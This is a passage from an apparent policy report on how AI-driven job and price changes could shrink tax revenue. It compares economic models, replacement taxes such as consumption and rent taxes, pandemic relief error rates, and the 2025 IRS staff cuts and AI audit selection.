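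That need for money also limits the other routes, because foreign and crypto earnings often end up in a domestic bank account. American banks report the interest on an account but not the deposits. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that they also report the total paid into and out of each account every year, but Congress dropped the proposal after banks and privacy campaigners objected. Such a report would show that a designer who declared $20,000 had received $72,000, whichever platform or client had paid her. It would not separate her fees from gifts, loans or transfers between her own accounts, and she could still overstate her costs.

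## Models of AI's effect on tax revenue

Reporting rules determine how much income a tax authority can see. Economists who model AI's effect on public finances mostly ask how much income there will be and at what rates the law will tax it. Their estimates run from a gain of $216 billion for the US government by 2030 to a 15 percent fall in an average rich country's revenue over ten years. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about growth, jobs, prices and who owns the AI. These economists pay little attention to whether people would hide more of their income.

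### Jobs and prices

Price and Suresh organised their RAND study around whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell their systems at about what they cost to run. The table shows the four combinations for $100 of wages that an employer stops paying because it uses AI instead. The tax rates are those from the earlier example, 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on profit, so the government used to collect $30 on those wages.

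| | AI at monopoly prices | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worker finds a new job at the same pay | $45 ($30 on wages, $15 on the AI company's profit) | $30 on wages |
| Worker finds no job | $15 on profit | Nothing |

These calculations leave out the time workers spend between jobs. Price and Suresh simulated one case in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and another in which it replaces everyone. They conclude that even if displaced workers looked for work and found similar pay, the shock to the budget would be as large as in a recession.

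The Treasury fares worst when AI is cheap and no new jobs appear. Customers gain $100 through lower prices, but they owe no income tax on it. Price and Suresh expect AI services with almost no profit margin to undercut many firms, which would also reduce corporate tax revenue. If prices dropped across the economy, tax revenue in dollars could shrink while the country produced as much as before. The government's debts would stay the same in dollars and become harder to repay.

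*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026), a shorter RAND brief, cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers would lose the most. Income tax rates rise with income, so revenue would fall by a larger percentage than hours. Suppose a lawyer earning $250,000 pays 30 percent in federal tax, or $75,000, and a care worker earning $40,000 pays 15 percent, or $6,000. If the lawyer lost her job and became a care worker, the statistics would still count her as employed, but the government would lose $69,000 a year.

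Price, Martineau and Wenger attribute two-thirds of federal revenue to taxes on labour, which is close to the share that employers send in.

### A budget equation for Europe

European governments pay for health care and schools out of taxes, so AI could change their spending as well as their revenue. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled both for the 27 EU countries, starting from a budget equation:

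b = s_E − τ_L × s_L − τ_K × (1 − s_L) − τ_c × (1 − s_E) − τ̃

Here b is the deficit before interest payments, s_E is spending on public services and s_L is the labour share. All three are shares of value added, which is roughly a country's output before taxes on products. τ_L, τ_K and τ_c are the tax rates on income from work, income from capital and private consumption. The last term, τ̃, is other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. The model has no investment, so private consumption is all value added not spent on public services, or 1 − s_E.

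| Item, EU in 2023 | Calculation | Share of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on public services | | 18.3% |
| Tax on labour | 37.0% × 51.9% | 19.2% |
| Tax on capital income | 19.6% × 48.1% | 9.4% |
| Tax on consumption | 19.6% × 81.7% | 16.0% |

The three taxes raise 44.6 percent of value added. After spending on public services, 26.3 percent remains for pensions and the rest of the budget. If the labour share falls by one point and nothing else changes, labour tax revenue drops by 0.37 points and capital tax revenue rises by about 0.2 points. This tax-base effect increases the deficit by 0.17 points.

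In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of the private sector's tasks and 2.5 points of those in public services, initially doing each task for 20 percent less than a worker. Output grows by 12 percent, wages by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, which adds 0.79 points to the deficit. Receipts from labour and capital together grow by about 9 percent, less than output.

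Public services need many staff, so higher wages make them more expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Here it accounts for only 0.09 points of the total increase in the deficit, which is 0.87 points of value added.

This result depends on governments expanding public services as demand grows. If they instead kept the amount of schooling and health care fixed, the saving on services would outweigh the lost tax and the deficit would fall by 1.54 points. But private consumption would grow by 17 percent in the meantime, and voters might not accept public services that did not grow too. Bastani and colleagues also calculate that public services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, compared with the 11.3 percent that people would want.

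Automating public services faster makes the deficit slightly larger. It grows by 0.83 points if machines take over 5 points of private tasks and no public ones, and by 0.92 points if they also take over 5 points of public tasks. Automation makes public services cheaper, but the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital, and people want more services as the economy grows.

The deficit grows by 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia. Slovakia taxes labour 29 percentage points more heavily than capital, compared with about 7 in Luxembourg. This gap between labour and capital taxes accounts for most of the variation in deficit growth among member states.

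Cash benefits could also offset the loss if they grew more slowly than value added. They equal 17.6 percent of value added in the EU, and if they rose only in line with wages, that share would fall by 1.5 percentage points in the main scenario. But the model assumes full employment. If AI put people out of work, more people would claim benefits and fewer would pay tax on wages.

### Growth and spending in American models

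Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, which studies federal policy, are more optimistic. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, about 4 percent of what the government collected in fiscal 2025. They warn that the gain would be smaller if growth went mainly to capital.

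The top federal rates are 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). At these rates, profit paid out to a top-rate shareholder is taxed more than salary. If a company earns $100, it pays $21, and the shareholder who receives the remaining $79 pays another $18.80, for a total of $39.80, compared with $37 of income tax on $100 of salary. The government would collect less from capital because much of the profit escapes the second tax, either because retirement accounts and endowments own the shares or because shareholders do not sell them. The government then collects $21 or less.

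Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, looked at how AI could affect federal debt over 30 years. In their first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years the economy is 16 percent larger than the CBO projects, and debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP. Without the boost, the CBO expects debt to rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP.

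Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and the rest from the effect of higher output and interest rates on existing debt. Spending lags partly because Social Security benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices, not output.

In the fourth scenario, AI permanently reduces the number of workers by 6 percent, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. Dynan and colleagues assume that extra investment makes up for the lost labour, so output keeps growing. Despite the job losses, debt ends up lower than the CBO projects. Across all four scenarios, the reduction is 39 to 49 percent of GDP, according to an interview published by Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences.

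They doubt that the government would keep the whole improvement. Over the past six decades, federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP, and neither has most spending outside the largest benefit programmes. This suggests that Congress would spend much of the gain or cut taxes. It also makes the version of the European model in which services keep pace with demand more plausible than the one in which services are fixed.

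ITIF built the simplest model to argue that the tax base is safe. Revenue starts at about 17 percent of output, and labour income bears a 17 percent tax, so each point off the labour share costs about 1 percent of revenue. If output grows at a rate g and the labour share has fallen by d after n years, then:

revenue in year n / revenue in year 0 ≈ (1 + g)^n × (1 − d)

ITIF bases its growth rate, g, on past GDP growth, and its results imply a nominal rate of about 4.5 percent a year. Lowering the labour share one point at a time, it finds that the share would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year to push revenue below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. To hold revenue at that level, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent by year ten. The labour share is at a record low, but nothing in the data suggests a decline that fast.

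But revenue growth is a weak test of whether public finances are safe, because government costs also rise with prices, wages and an ageing population. In ITIF's model, if the labour share fell from 57 to 52 percent over ten years instead of one, revenue would still rise by nearly half, though in year ten it would be about $365 billion, or 5 percent, lower than with a stable labour share.

ITIF counts no extra tax on the capital income that replaces wages, which exaggerates the revenue loss. But it applies an average tax rate to all labour income, which understates the loss if AI mainly displaces high earners.

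### Why the estimates differ

The most pessimistic revenue estimates come from the Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share AI's economic gains. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, simulated six scenarios for an average OECD country. Tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and up to 15 percent lower in the least favourable. With support for displaced workers included, the decline is up to 28 percent.

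| Model | Place | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Suresh | United States | Federal revenue | Higher profits do not make up for lost tax on wages |
| Iselin and Nunn | United States | Federal revenue by 2030 | Up by as much as $216 billion |
| Dynan and colleagues | United States | Federal debt after 30 years | Lower by 39 to 49 percent of GDP |
| ITIF | United States | Revenue in dollars | Falls only if the labour share drops about 5 points in one year |
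| Bastani and colleagues | EU | Deficit before interest | Up 0.87 points of value added, or down 1.54 with fixed services |
| Ieong and colleagues | Average OECD country | Revenue over ten years | Flat to 15 percent lower |

Some of these results are compatible because they measure different things. Revenue can rise in dollars but fall as a share of output, and a government can still end up with less debt if its spending grows more slowly than the economy.

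Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about economic growth. Dynan and colleagues assume that AI makes the economy larger even when it removes jobs. Price and Suresh expect job losses to reduce household spending, which would hurt other businesses and further reduce tax receipts. Both effects could occur, with job losses coming first and output gains later.

Foreign ownership could matter more than any other assumption. Ieong and colleagues note that governments may be unable to tax AI profits that go to companies based abroad. Bastani and colleagues modeled an extreme case in which foreign investors own all the capital that AI adds and pay tax only in their home countries. The EU deficit then grows by 2.9 points of value added, even with fixed public services. The United States is home to many of the leading AI companies, so it would gain from this shift in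 tax revenue, which partly explains why the American models' results look better.

The models also differ in how they treat unemployment and prices. Price and Suresh, like Ieong and colleagues, include workers who do not find new jobs, while Bastani and colleagues do not. AI's gains can also reach consumers as cheaper or free services, which raises living standards without creating income to tax. Bastani and colleagues hold the price of private goods constant, so their model cannot capture this effect.

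### The compliance effect the models omit

Bastani and colleagues use effective tax rates, which divide the tax that governments collected in 2023 by the income that people earned. These rates already include evasion because they correspond to t × s in the earlier formula for revenue. By holding them fixed, Bastani and colleagues implicitly assume that people will keep hiding the same share of each type of income. ITIF also fixes its tax rate. Price and Suresh vary jobs and prices, and Ieong and colleagues add foreign profits and the cost of supporting workers, but neither study treats evasion as a separate cause of lost revenue.

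The omitted effect could be large. At unchanged tax rates, moving $1 trillion of American wages into self-employment that nobody reports could reduce tax revenue by between $27 billion and $162 billion a year. A loss at the top of that range would cancel three-quarters of the best-case gain that Iselin and Nunn project.

The omission matters most in Price and Suresh's cheap-AI case, where freelancers and small firms could do more of the work themselves. It matters less if a few large AI companies charge monopoly prices and receive most of the income.

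National accounts also make it harder to separate the two kinds of loss. They record self-employed people's earnings as mixed income, which combines pay and profit, and Bastani and colleagues count all of it as capital income. Suppose a designer leaves a firm and earns the same €40,000 on her own. At the EU's average effective rates, the tax on her income falls from €14,800 to €7,840. The whole drop would look like a tax-base effect, even if the law taxed her exactly as before and the lower average rate reflected evasion. When Bastani and colleagues instead treat two-thirds of mixed income as pay, Greece, where many people are self-employed, drops from second to twenty-third among the 27 countries ranked by increase in the deficit.

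### Taxation after wages

Most of these scenarios keep a large role for human work, but Price and Suresh's case in which AI replaces everyone is an exception. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider what governments should tax if machines could do almost all valuable work, and they divide the transition into two stages.

In the first stage, labour loses its economic importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood prove that the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches one. A 37 percent tax on labour raises 19 percent of output when labour earns 52 percent of output, but a 60 percent tax raises only 6 percent when labour earns 10 percent.

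They recommend consumption taxes as the main replacement, because these fall on everyone's spending power whatever its source. Suppose someone has $50,000 in savings, earns another $50,000 and spends it all. With a 25 percent tax on top of prices, she gets goods worth $80,000 and the government gets $20,000. A 20 percent tax on both her wages and savings would have the same result. But a consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't discourage future saving, whereas a tax on the normal return to capital, which is the return investors need to make an investment worthwhile, does.

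Economists generally advise governments to tax most goods at the same rate and use income tax to redistribute. Korinek and Lockwood argue that if labour taxes no longer raised much, it could make sense to tax goods at different rates, partly because taxes on some goods are easier to evade than taxes on others.

In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it, for example to build more machines. A consumption tax would miss that share because no person consumes it, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking more each year slows the growth of the stock. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate on the stock equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 percent. At that rate, a tax on AI capital worth $100 trillion would raise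 $4 trillion a year.

### Who would pay the replacement taxes

A tax that is efficient in theory works only if the government can find those who owe it. The table lists the main proposals by who would remit the tax.

| Source of revenue | Who would pay | How many payers | What the authority could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Businesses that sell to households | Millions | Sales by large shops, but few sales by freelancers |
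| Rents from land | Landowners | Millions | Who owns each plot, though its value needs an estimate |
| Rents from AI companies | Companies with unusually high profits | Few | Total profit, but not which part is rent |
| Computing power | Owners of data centres | Few | Large sites inside the country |
| AI output | Companies that sell AI services | Few large ones | Metered use, but not models that people run themselves |
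| Public ownership | Nobody, since the state collects dividends | None | Company accounts |

A consumption tax recovers some of the revenue lost to income tax evasion. If a designer hides $30,000 of income and spends it all in shops that add a 20 percent tax to their prices, the government collects $5,000 of the $9,000 it lost at a 30 percent income tax rate. But if she sells to households, hiding those sales also evades the consumption tax due on them. The United States would have to build a new system, because consumption taxes provide only a small share of federal revenue, according to a Brookings summary of Korinek and Lockwood's work.

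Rents are returns above the normal level, from land, radio spectrum, unique data or a monopoly. If governments can identify rents, they can tax them without discouraging investment. One method is a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. Suppose the tax is 30 percent, the normal return is 10 percent and a company invests $100. It saves $30 in tax now. If it receives $110 a year later, it pays $33, which is worth $30 today, so the net tax is zero. If it receives $150, it pays $45, worth about $41 today, and the net tax of about $11 falls entirely on the rent.

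The method works only if the government also pays the $30 to companies that make no profit, which would give dishonest owners a reason to report investments they never made. High profits can also be a reward for risk. If one AI company in ten succeeds, its large return partly compensates investors for the nine failures, so taxing that return as rent would discourage future attempts.

AI output is easier to count because companies already charge many customers by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Korinek and Lockwood support taxes on tokens and robot services in the first stage, but only when households buy them, because taxing business use would distort production. AI companies would then have to distinguish households from businesses, and a freelancer could buy a personal subscription as a business expense. People could also avoid the tax by running downloadable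 models on their own computers.

A tax on household spending on AI would raise little. If 100 million American households each spent $20 a month on AI, a 20 percent tax would bring in $4.8 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of federal revenue. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes an excise tax on AI, notes that excises generally provide a small and volatile part of government revenue. It also considers it misguided to base policy now on the assumption that AI will soon cause unprecedented disruption.

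Taxes on computing power also have few payers, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Korinek and Lockwood still advise against them until the second stage, because they would fall on a tool that businesses use to produce other things.

Some tax scholars prefer to use existing taxes. The tax lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah thinks it may be easier to raise revenue through corporate tax, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. He sees AI taxes mainly as a way to regulate, for instance by imposing a penalty when a system defames someone. Bret Bogenschneider also favours corporate tax and points out that AI systems do not pay the sales and property taxes that human workers do. ITEP's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) lists stronger taxes on large corporations and wealthy investors among Congress's options, along with taxes on specific costs of AI. Corporate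 tax has few large payers, but they report their own profits and can shift them abroad. Price and Suresh would combine higher corporate taxes with rules against moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries.

Public ownership avoids the collection problem, because a state fund that owned 10 percent of an AI company would receive 10 percent of any dividend without anyone having to declare it. Korinek and Lockwood recommend such funds as preparation for the first stage, because they pay off only if AI companies do well, which is when the government is most likely to need the money. But the state must first buy the shares, and it would lose money if the companies failed. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. These clauses are voluntary, so they would bind only the companies that sign.

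### Whether taxing AI would drive it away

ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would reduce the return on AI investment and weaken the United States against China. Many technology companies also pay for research out of their profits, so taxing those profits could slow innovation. Economists have long argued for taxing labour instead because workers are less likely to move than capital.

Bastani and colleagues' simulations test part of this objection. In the version where foreigners own all the new capital, taxing its income where the machines operate instead of where the owners live reduces the growth in the EU deficit from 2.9 to 0.8 points of value added. With fixed public services, the deficit grows by 0.2 points under the same tax. Taxing by location therefore recovers most of the loss, as long as the owners accept a lower return after tax.

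If they refuse, they will invest less until their return is back to normal. The model's wage equation makes it possible to estimate the cost. When capital does a share I of the tasks and firms rent it at a price R, wages are proportional to:

(1 / R)^(I / (1 − I))

For the EU private sector I is 0.539, so a 1 percent rise in the price of capital lowers wages by about 1.2 percent. Suppose firms pay $100,000 in wages and $117,000 to owners of capital, and the government adds a 5 percent tax on the owners' income. The tax would raise $5,850 if nothing else changed. But if investors insist on the same return after tax, the price of capital rises by 5.3 percent, the capital stock shrinks by about 10 percent and wages fall by 6 percent. The new tax then raises about $5,500, but the 37 percent tax on wages raises about $2,150 less, so the government gains $3,350 overall.

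In this example, the government collects 57 percent of the revenue it expected, and workers bear much of the cost. At a rate of about 10 percent, the tax would eliminate the 20 percent saving that made machines cheaper than people, and firms would start to return tasks to workers. If capital could not move at all, the tax would raise the full $5,850 and the owners of capital would bear it. The real effect probably lies between these two cases. A single small country is closer to the first case than the EU as a whole is, because investors can more easily take their capital elsewhere.

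The objection applies much less to taxes on land, which cannot move, or to consumption taxes, which depend on where customers live. An AI company that moved its data centres abroad would still owe tax on sales to European households. That tax would be harder to collect, because a foreign seller might not register, just as some foreign banks did not report their Danish customers.

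## Pandemic relief and the US tax agency's staff cuts as test cases

The revenue models assume that governments can still find taxpayers and check what they declare. Two recent episodes removed part of that ability. In 2020, governments had to support millions of people who had no employer to confirm what they earned. In 2025, the IRS lost more than a quarter of its staff while employers kept reporting wages.

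### Paying people who have no payroll record

When the pandemic closed businesses in spring 2020, American states already held the records they needed to pay laid-off employees. Employers report each worker's wages to the state every quarter, so an unemployment office can look up what a claimant earned and ask the employer why the job ended. States have no such records for freelancers, who normally cannot claim unemployment benefits. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for them. Claimants had to state that they had lost their work because of the pandemic, and for the rest of that year they could get the minimum benefit without documents showing that they had worked.

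The minimum benefit was small, but until the end of July a federal supplement added $600 a week to every unemployment payment. Someone with a stolen identity and an invented business could therefore collect $700 a week or more. The programme was also slow to start, with states taking an average of 38 days after the law passed to make their first PUA payments, according to the Labor Department's inspector general. Congress did not require proof of work until the end of 2020.

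Britain paid both groups through its tax authority, HMRC. The furlough scheme covered 80 percent of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. A separate scheme gave self-employed people 80 percent of their average past profits, with the same cap. The table compares the four programmes.

| Programme | What officials could check | Time to start | Official estimate of wrong payments |
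|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment insurance for employees | Employers' quarterly wage reports | Already running | About 19% in 2021, 22% in 2022 |
| US PUA for the self-employed | Claimants' own statements, until 2021 | 38 days from the law to first payments | 35.9% |
| UK furlough scheme | Employers' payroll reports | 31 days from announcement to first claims | 8.7% in 2020–21 |
| UK self-employed scheme | Past tax returns | 48 days from announcement to first claims | 2.5% in 2020–21 |

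The American rates include payments for which a state could not show that the claimant qualified, so they are not fraud rates and are not comparable with the British ones. Within the United States, PUA had a much higher rate than the programme for employees. The employee programme also deteriorated, because wage records help only if officials have time to use them. Its rate was about 9 percent before the pandemic and more than doubled when states relaxed their checks to deal with the surge in claims.

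The British figures weaken the argument that governments need employers' records to pay people accurately. HMRC first estimated that error and fraud took a much smaller share of the self-employed scheme than of the furlough scheme. It later lowered its combined estimate for all its pandemic schemes, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the low figure for the self-employed makes sense, because HMRC calculated eligibility and payment amounts from tax returns claimants had already filed. They only had to confirm that the pandemic had hurt their business, so they had little opportunity to inflate a claim. Employers calculated their own furlough claims, and HMRC could not tell from payroll records whether a furloughed employee was still working.

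HMRC achieved this accuracy partly by leaving people out. About 3.4 million of the roughly 5 million people with self-employment income met the conditions. The scheme excluded anyone with profits above £50,000 and anyone who got less than half of their income from self-employment. People who had started trading after April 2019 had not yet filed a return, so they got nothing until the government admitted about 600,000 of them in 2021. Owners of one-person companies who paid themselves mainly in dividends could claim furlough support only for their small salaries. The furlough scheme also excluded people whose new employers had not reported them by a cut-off date in March 2020.

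A low error rate also does not mean the money was well spent. For most of the scheme, a designer whose profits fell by 10 percent could get the same grant as one who lost all profit, and HMRC did not count this as an error because the rules allowed it.

If AI quickly pushed many people into self-employment, most of them would be new starters, the group that Britain could not initially pay. Old payroll records would still show a government what they had earned as employees, but not what their new businesses earned. But support based on tax returns gives people a reason to declare income, as Mexico's pension reform did, because a freelancer who had hidden half of her profits got a smaller grant.

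Congress has since created a small test of what happens when employers don't report information about their employees. People could deduct part of their overtime pay from their 2025 income, but the law excused employers from reporting the qualifying amount in the first year. Holtzblatt (2026), an economist at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that 25 million filers had claimed the deduction by mid-April. That was about 18 percent of the returns the IRS had processed, while the center had estimated that 9 percent of tax units, roughly households, would benefit. Holtzblatt thinks differences in definition probably do not explain a gap this large. Some of the gap may come from confusion, because the deduction covers only the overtime premium and some occupations do not qualify.

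### Why the IRS lost its staff

The IRS shrank from about 102,000 employees before the 2025 filing season to about 74,000 a year later, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the agency's internal watchdog for taxpayers. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits, puts the loss at 28,312 people between January 2025 and March 2026. Holtzblatt gives a smaller figure, 19 percent of staff by October 2025, so the size of the cut depends somewhat on the dates used.

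The staff cuts were a political decision, not a result of AI's effect on jobs. President Trump's administration set out to shrink the federal government and offered employees several months' pay to resign. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) quotes the Treasury's inspector general for tax attributing the loss of audit and collection staff to that effort. The administration also temporarily reassigned about 250 criminal investigators at a time to immigration enforcement in 2025 and early 2026, according to Brookings' *Compliance and enforcement*.

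Congress had already been changing the agency's size for political reasons. Holtzblatt calculates that lawmakers cut its budget by 23 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2021. In 2022 they gave it nearly $80 billion over ten years, and starting in 2023 they took back $53 billion, including 92 percent of the money for enforcement. During these years, employers were withholding tax from a growing number of wage earners.

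The staff cuts are therefore evidence about how governments adapt, not evidence that a decline in wage employment weakens them. The argument that rich countries will build new ways to collect tax depends on their wanting to, but the United States reduced its capacity in a year of record tax revenue. The agency's leaders did cite AI as a reason why fewer staff would be enough.

### Fewer audits and record revenue

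Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an article on a tax news site, reports the inspector general's figures. The IRS divides enforcement revenue by how it finds the money. Collection means pursuing debts it already knows about, and audits are the main way it finds hidden income.

| Enforcement revenue, billion dollars | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
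|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of known debts | 69.8 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Audits | 7.1 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Appeals and computer matching of documents | 9.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Total | 86.1 | 98.7 | 93.8 |

Audit revenue fell by 35 percent, or $3.5 billion, in fiscal 2025, out of a $4.9 billion drop in the total. The IRS also began 30 percent fewer audits of individuals. Taxgirl's counts for higher and lower earners imply a drop of only about 21 percent, but *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, gives a drop of more than 120,000 audits, which is consistent with the 30 percent figure.

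The pause in audits fell hardest on small businesses and the self-employed, the taxpayers most relevant to this question. Officials in the division that handles them told the inspector general that they had stopped opening new audits from March 2025 to the end of the fiscal year in September because they did not know what resources they would have. For about seven months, then, a sole proprietor who hid income that no third party had reported faced almost no risk of a new audit from that division.

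Some of the declines that critics attribute to the staff cuts began before them. WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* links the loss of auditors to a 76 percent fall in partnership audits between 2023 and 2025. The IRS started 6,709 of these audits in fiscal 2023, 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025, so 86 percent of the decline came in 2024, when staff numbers were still rising. The inspector general blames a reorganisation and training delays as well as the later cuts. The link to the cuts is clearer for audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more, which Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports dropped from 6,786 in fiscal 2025 to 2,264 in fiscal 2026.

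Total tax payments still reached a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025. The lost audit revenue was about 7 cents for every $100 the IRS collected. Employers kept withholding tax, and computers processed most returns without human help. The National Taxpayer Advocate expected trouble in the 2026 filing season but found that the agency did better than expected in most respects, which the Advocate attributes mostly to improved computer systems.

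People who needed to speak to someone did worse. Staff answered 31 percent of the 3.4 million calls to the telephone line for arranging to pay tax in instalments, after an average wait of 45 minutes. Freelancers, who have no tax withheld, are more likely than wage earners to need that line. The staff cuts probably had so little immediate effect on revenue because most income still arrived through payrolls. The same cuts would have done more damage if more people had been self-employed.

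### What the cuts may cost over ten years

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab estimate that the IRS's loss of about 28,000 employees will save the government $45 billion over ten years and cost it $643 billion in revenue, according to The Fiscal Times' *A Diminished IRS May Be Costing the US Billions*. The lost revenue averages about $64 billion a year, which equals 1.4 percentage points of tax compliance at the IRS's rate for converting compliance into revenue. It is about 40 percent of the worst-case loss from moving $1 trillion of wages into unreported self-employment.

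The estimate depends heavily on how taxpayers react. In 2025 the Budget Lab projected that cutting 22,000 jobs would cause a net loss of $198 billion over ten years, or as much as $1.9 trillion if people also became less honest, according to the Peterson Foundation. Economists have good evidence on how much an audit collects, but much weaker evidence on how many people would start cheating if audits became rare. In the Danish experiments, people declared more after an audit or the threat of one, which supports some such effect, but those trials were small and brief compared with a national cut in enforcement.

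In CBO's *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues*, cancelling $5 billion of IRS funding reduces revenue by $5.2 billion over ten years, or about $1 for each dollar cancelled, compared with $14 in the Budget Lab's estimate. The two estimates address different questions, since the CBO considered extra money that the agency had not yet spent and the Budget Lab considered trained staff who had already left. Both find a net loss. The true cost is more likely to be hundreds of billions of dollars than trillions, but nobody can observe it yet because audits that began in 2025 will take years to finish.

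The IRS has also postponed new tax gap estimates that would help to settle the matter. The agency was due to publish them in autumn 2025, covering tax year 2023, and still lists them as delayed, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, has questioned how useful the estimates are and told senators that he was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson, who set up one of the agency's research programmes, accepts that such a review may be worthwhile but argues that it should not delay scheduled updates.

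An estimate for 2023 would show how much tax people were evading before the 2025 staff cuts. Without that baseline, a later rise in evasion would be hard to attribute to the cuts. The same problem would arise if AI moved people off payrolls in the next few years.

### Can AI replace auditors?

The administration tells critics that technology can do the work with fewer people. Bisignano told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency uses AI to identify high-risk returns more accurately and audit fewer honest taxpayers (*Written testimony of the Honorable Frank J. Bisignano*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that investing in AI is more cost-effective than hiring more agents, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What Are The Trump Administration's Intentions For The IRS's Modernization?*. Bisignano has called concern about staff numbers "obsolete", The Spokesman-Review reports.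 Government Executive (2026) notes that no empirical assessment supports the current level of about 75,000 employees, and that Bisignano says he found none for the larger Biden-era workforce either.

The IRS has acted less confidently than it has spoken. In the middle of the 2026 filing season, it asked for permission to hire 8,000 people quickly, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026). *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the agency hired more than 4,000 people during the year but that its headcount barely changed.

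Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal 2026, which is the best figure on the administration's side. But audits supply only about 7 percent of that revenue, so the total could have risen by 12 percent even if audit revenue had halved, as long as everything else grew by 17 percent. Collection depends mostly on debts the IRS already knows about, and in 2024 the agency restarted automatic notices that it had paused during the pandemic. These notices also make the remaining staff look more productive. The agency's automated collection unit brought in $14.1 billion with 2,857 employees in fiscal 2025, compared with $12.7 billion with 4,828 the year before, but the inspector general warns against reading this as a simple gain in productivity.

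Automation suits this kind of work, because a computer can send a letter to anyone whose debt is on file. Choosing whom to audit is harder, and one direct test of AI for this has gone badly so far. The IRS used a model to screen more than 282,000 returns from large partnerships for tax year 2021, according to *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders*, an article by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The model flagged 1,617 returns, and staff narrowed these to 82 audits. By the end of 2025 they had closed 36, and 33 of those found nothing to correct. Of all partnership audits for that year, 47 percent found nothing, according to the inspector general's report, TIGTA (2026).

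The preliminary 92 percent failure rate probably exaggerates the problem, because audits that find nothing tend to finish first. If all 46 unfinished audits led to corrections, the final failure rate would be 40 percent, slightly better than usual. If none did, it would be 96 percent. The test also used an older model, and AI systems have improved greatly since. A modern system that could read a partnership's accounts might do much better than one that only ranks returns.

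A lack of staff also limited the test. The IRS ran the model only once, so it left out 2,204 returns that arrived after the cut-off date. In a separate project, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets did not add up. It got no answer from 163 and rejected 182 of the replies, but audited none of the 483 because it lacked the time and staff.

GAO (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the tax agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of the 126 were still in development. But an official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model for choosing audits because it might no longer have the staff to carry them out, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. Other officials pointed out that fewer audits produce less data for training models. For this reason, Holtzblatt argues that AI should supplement experienced employees, who have to teach the systems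 and judge their output. A quarter of the agency's technology staff left in the first five months of 2025.

Results from other countries on choosing audits are more encouraging. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, trained an algorithm on past audits of Italian sole proprietors. They estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with cases the algorithm chose would raise the evasion detected by up to 38 percent. With the full 38 percent gain, a tax authority that did 30 percent fewer audits would find only about 3 percent less evasion. But the algorithm learned from what auditors had found, so it would miss what they missed, such as hidden foreign accounts. Fewer audits would also deter less evasion, however well the authority chose them.

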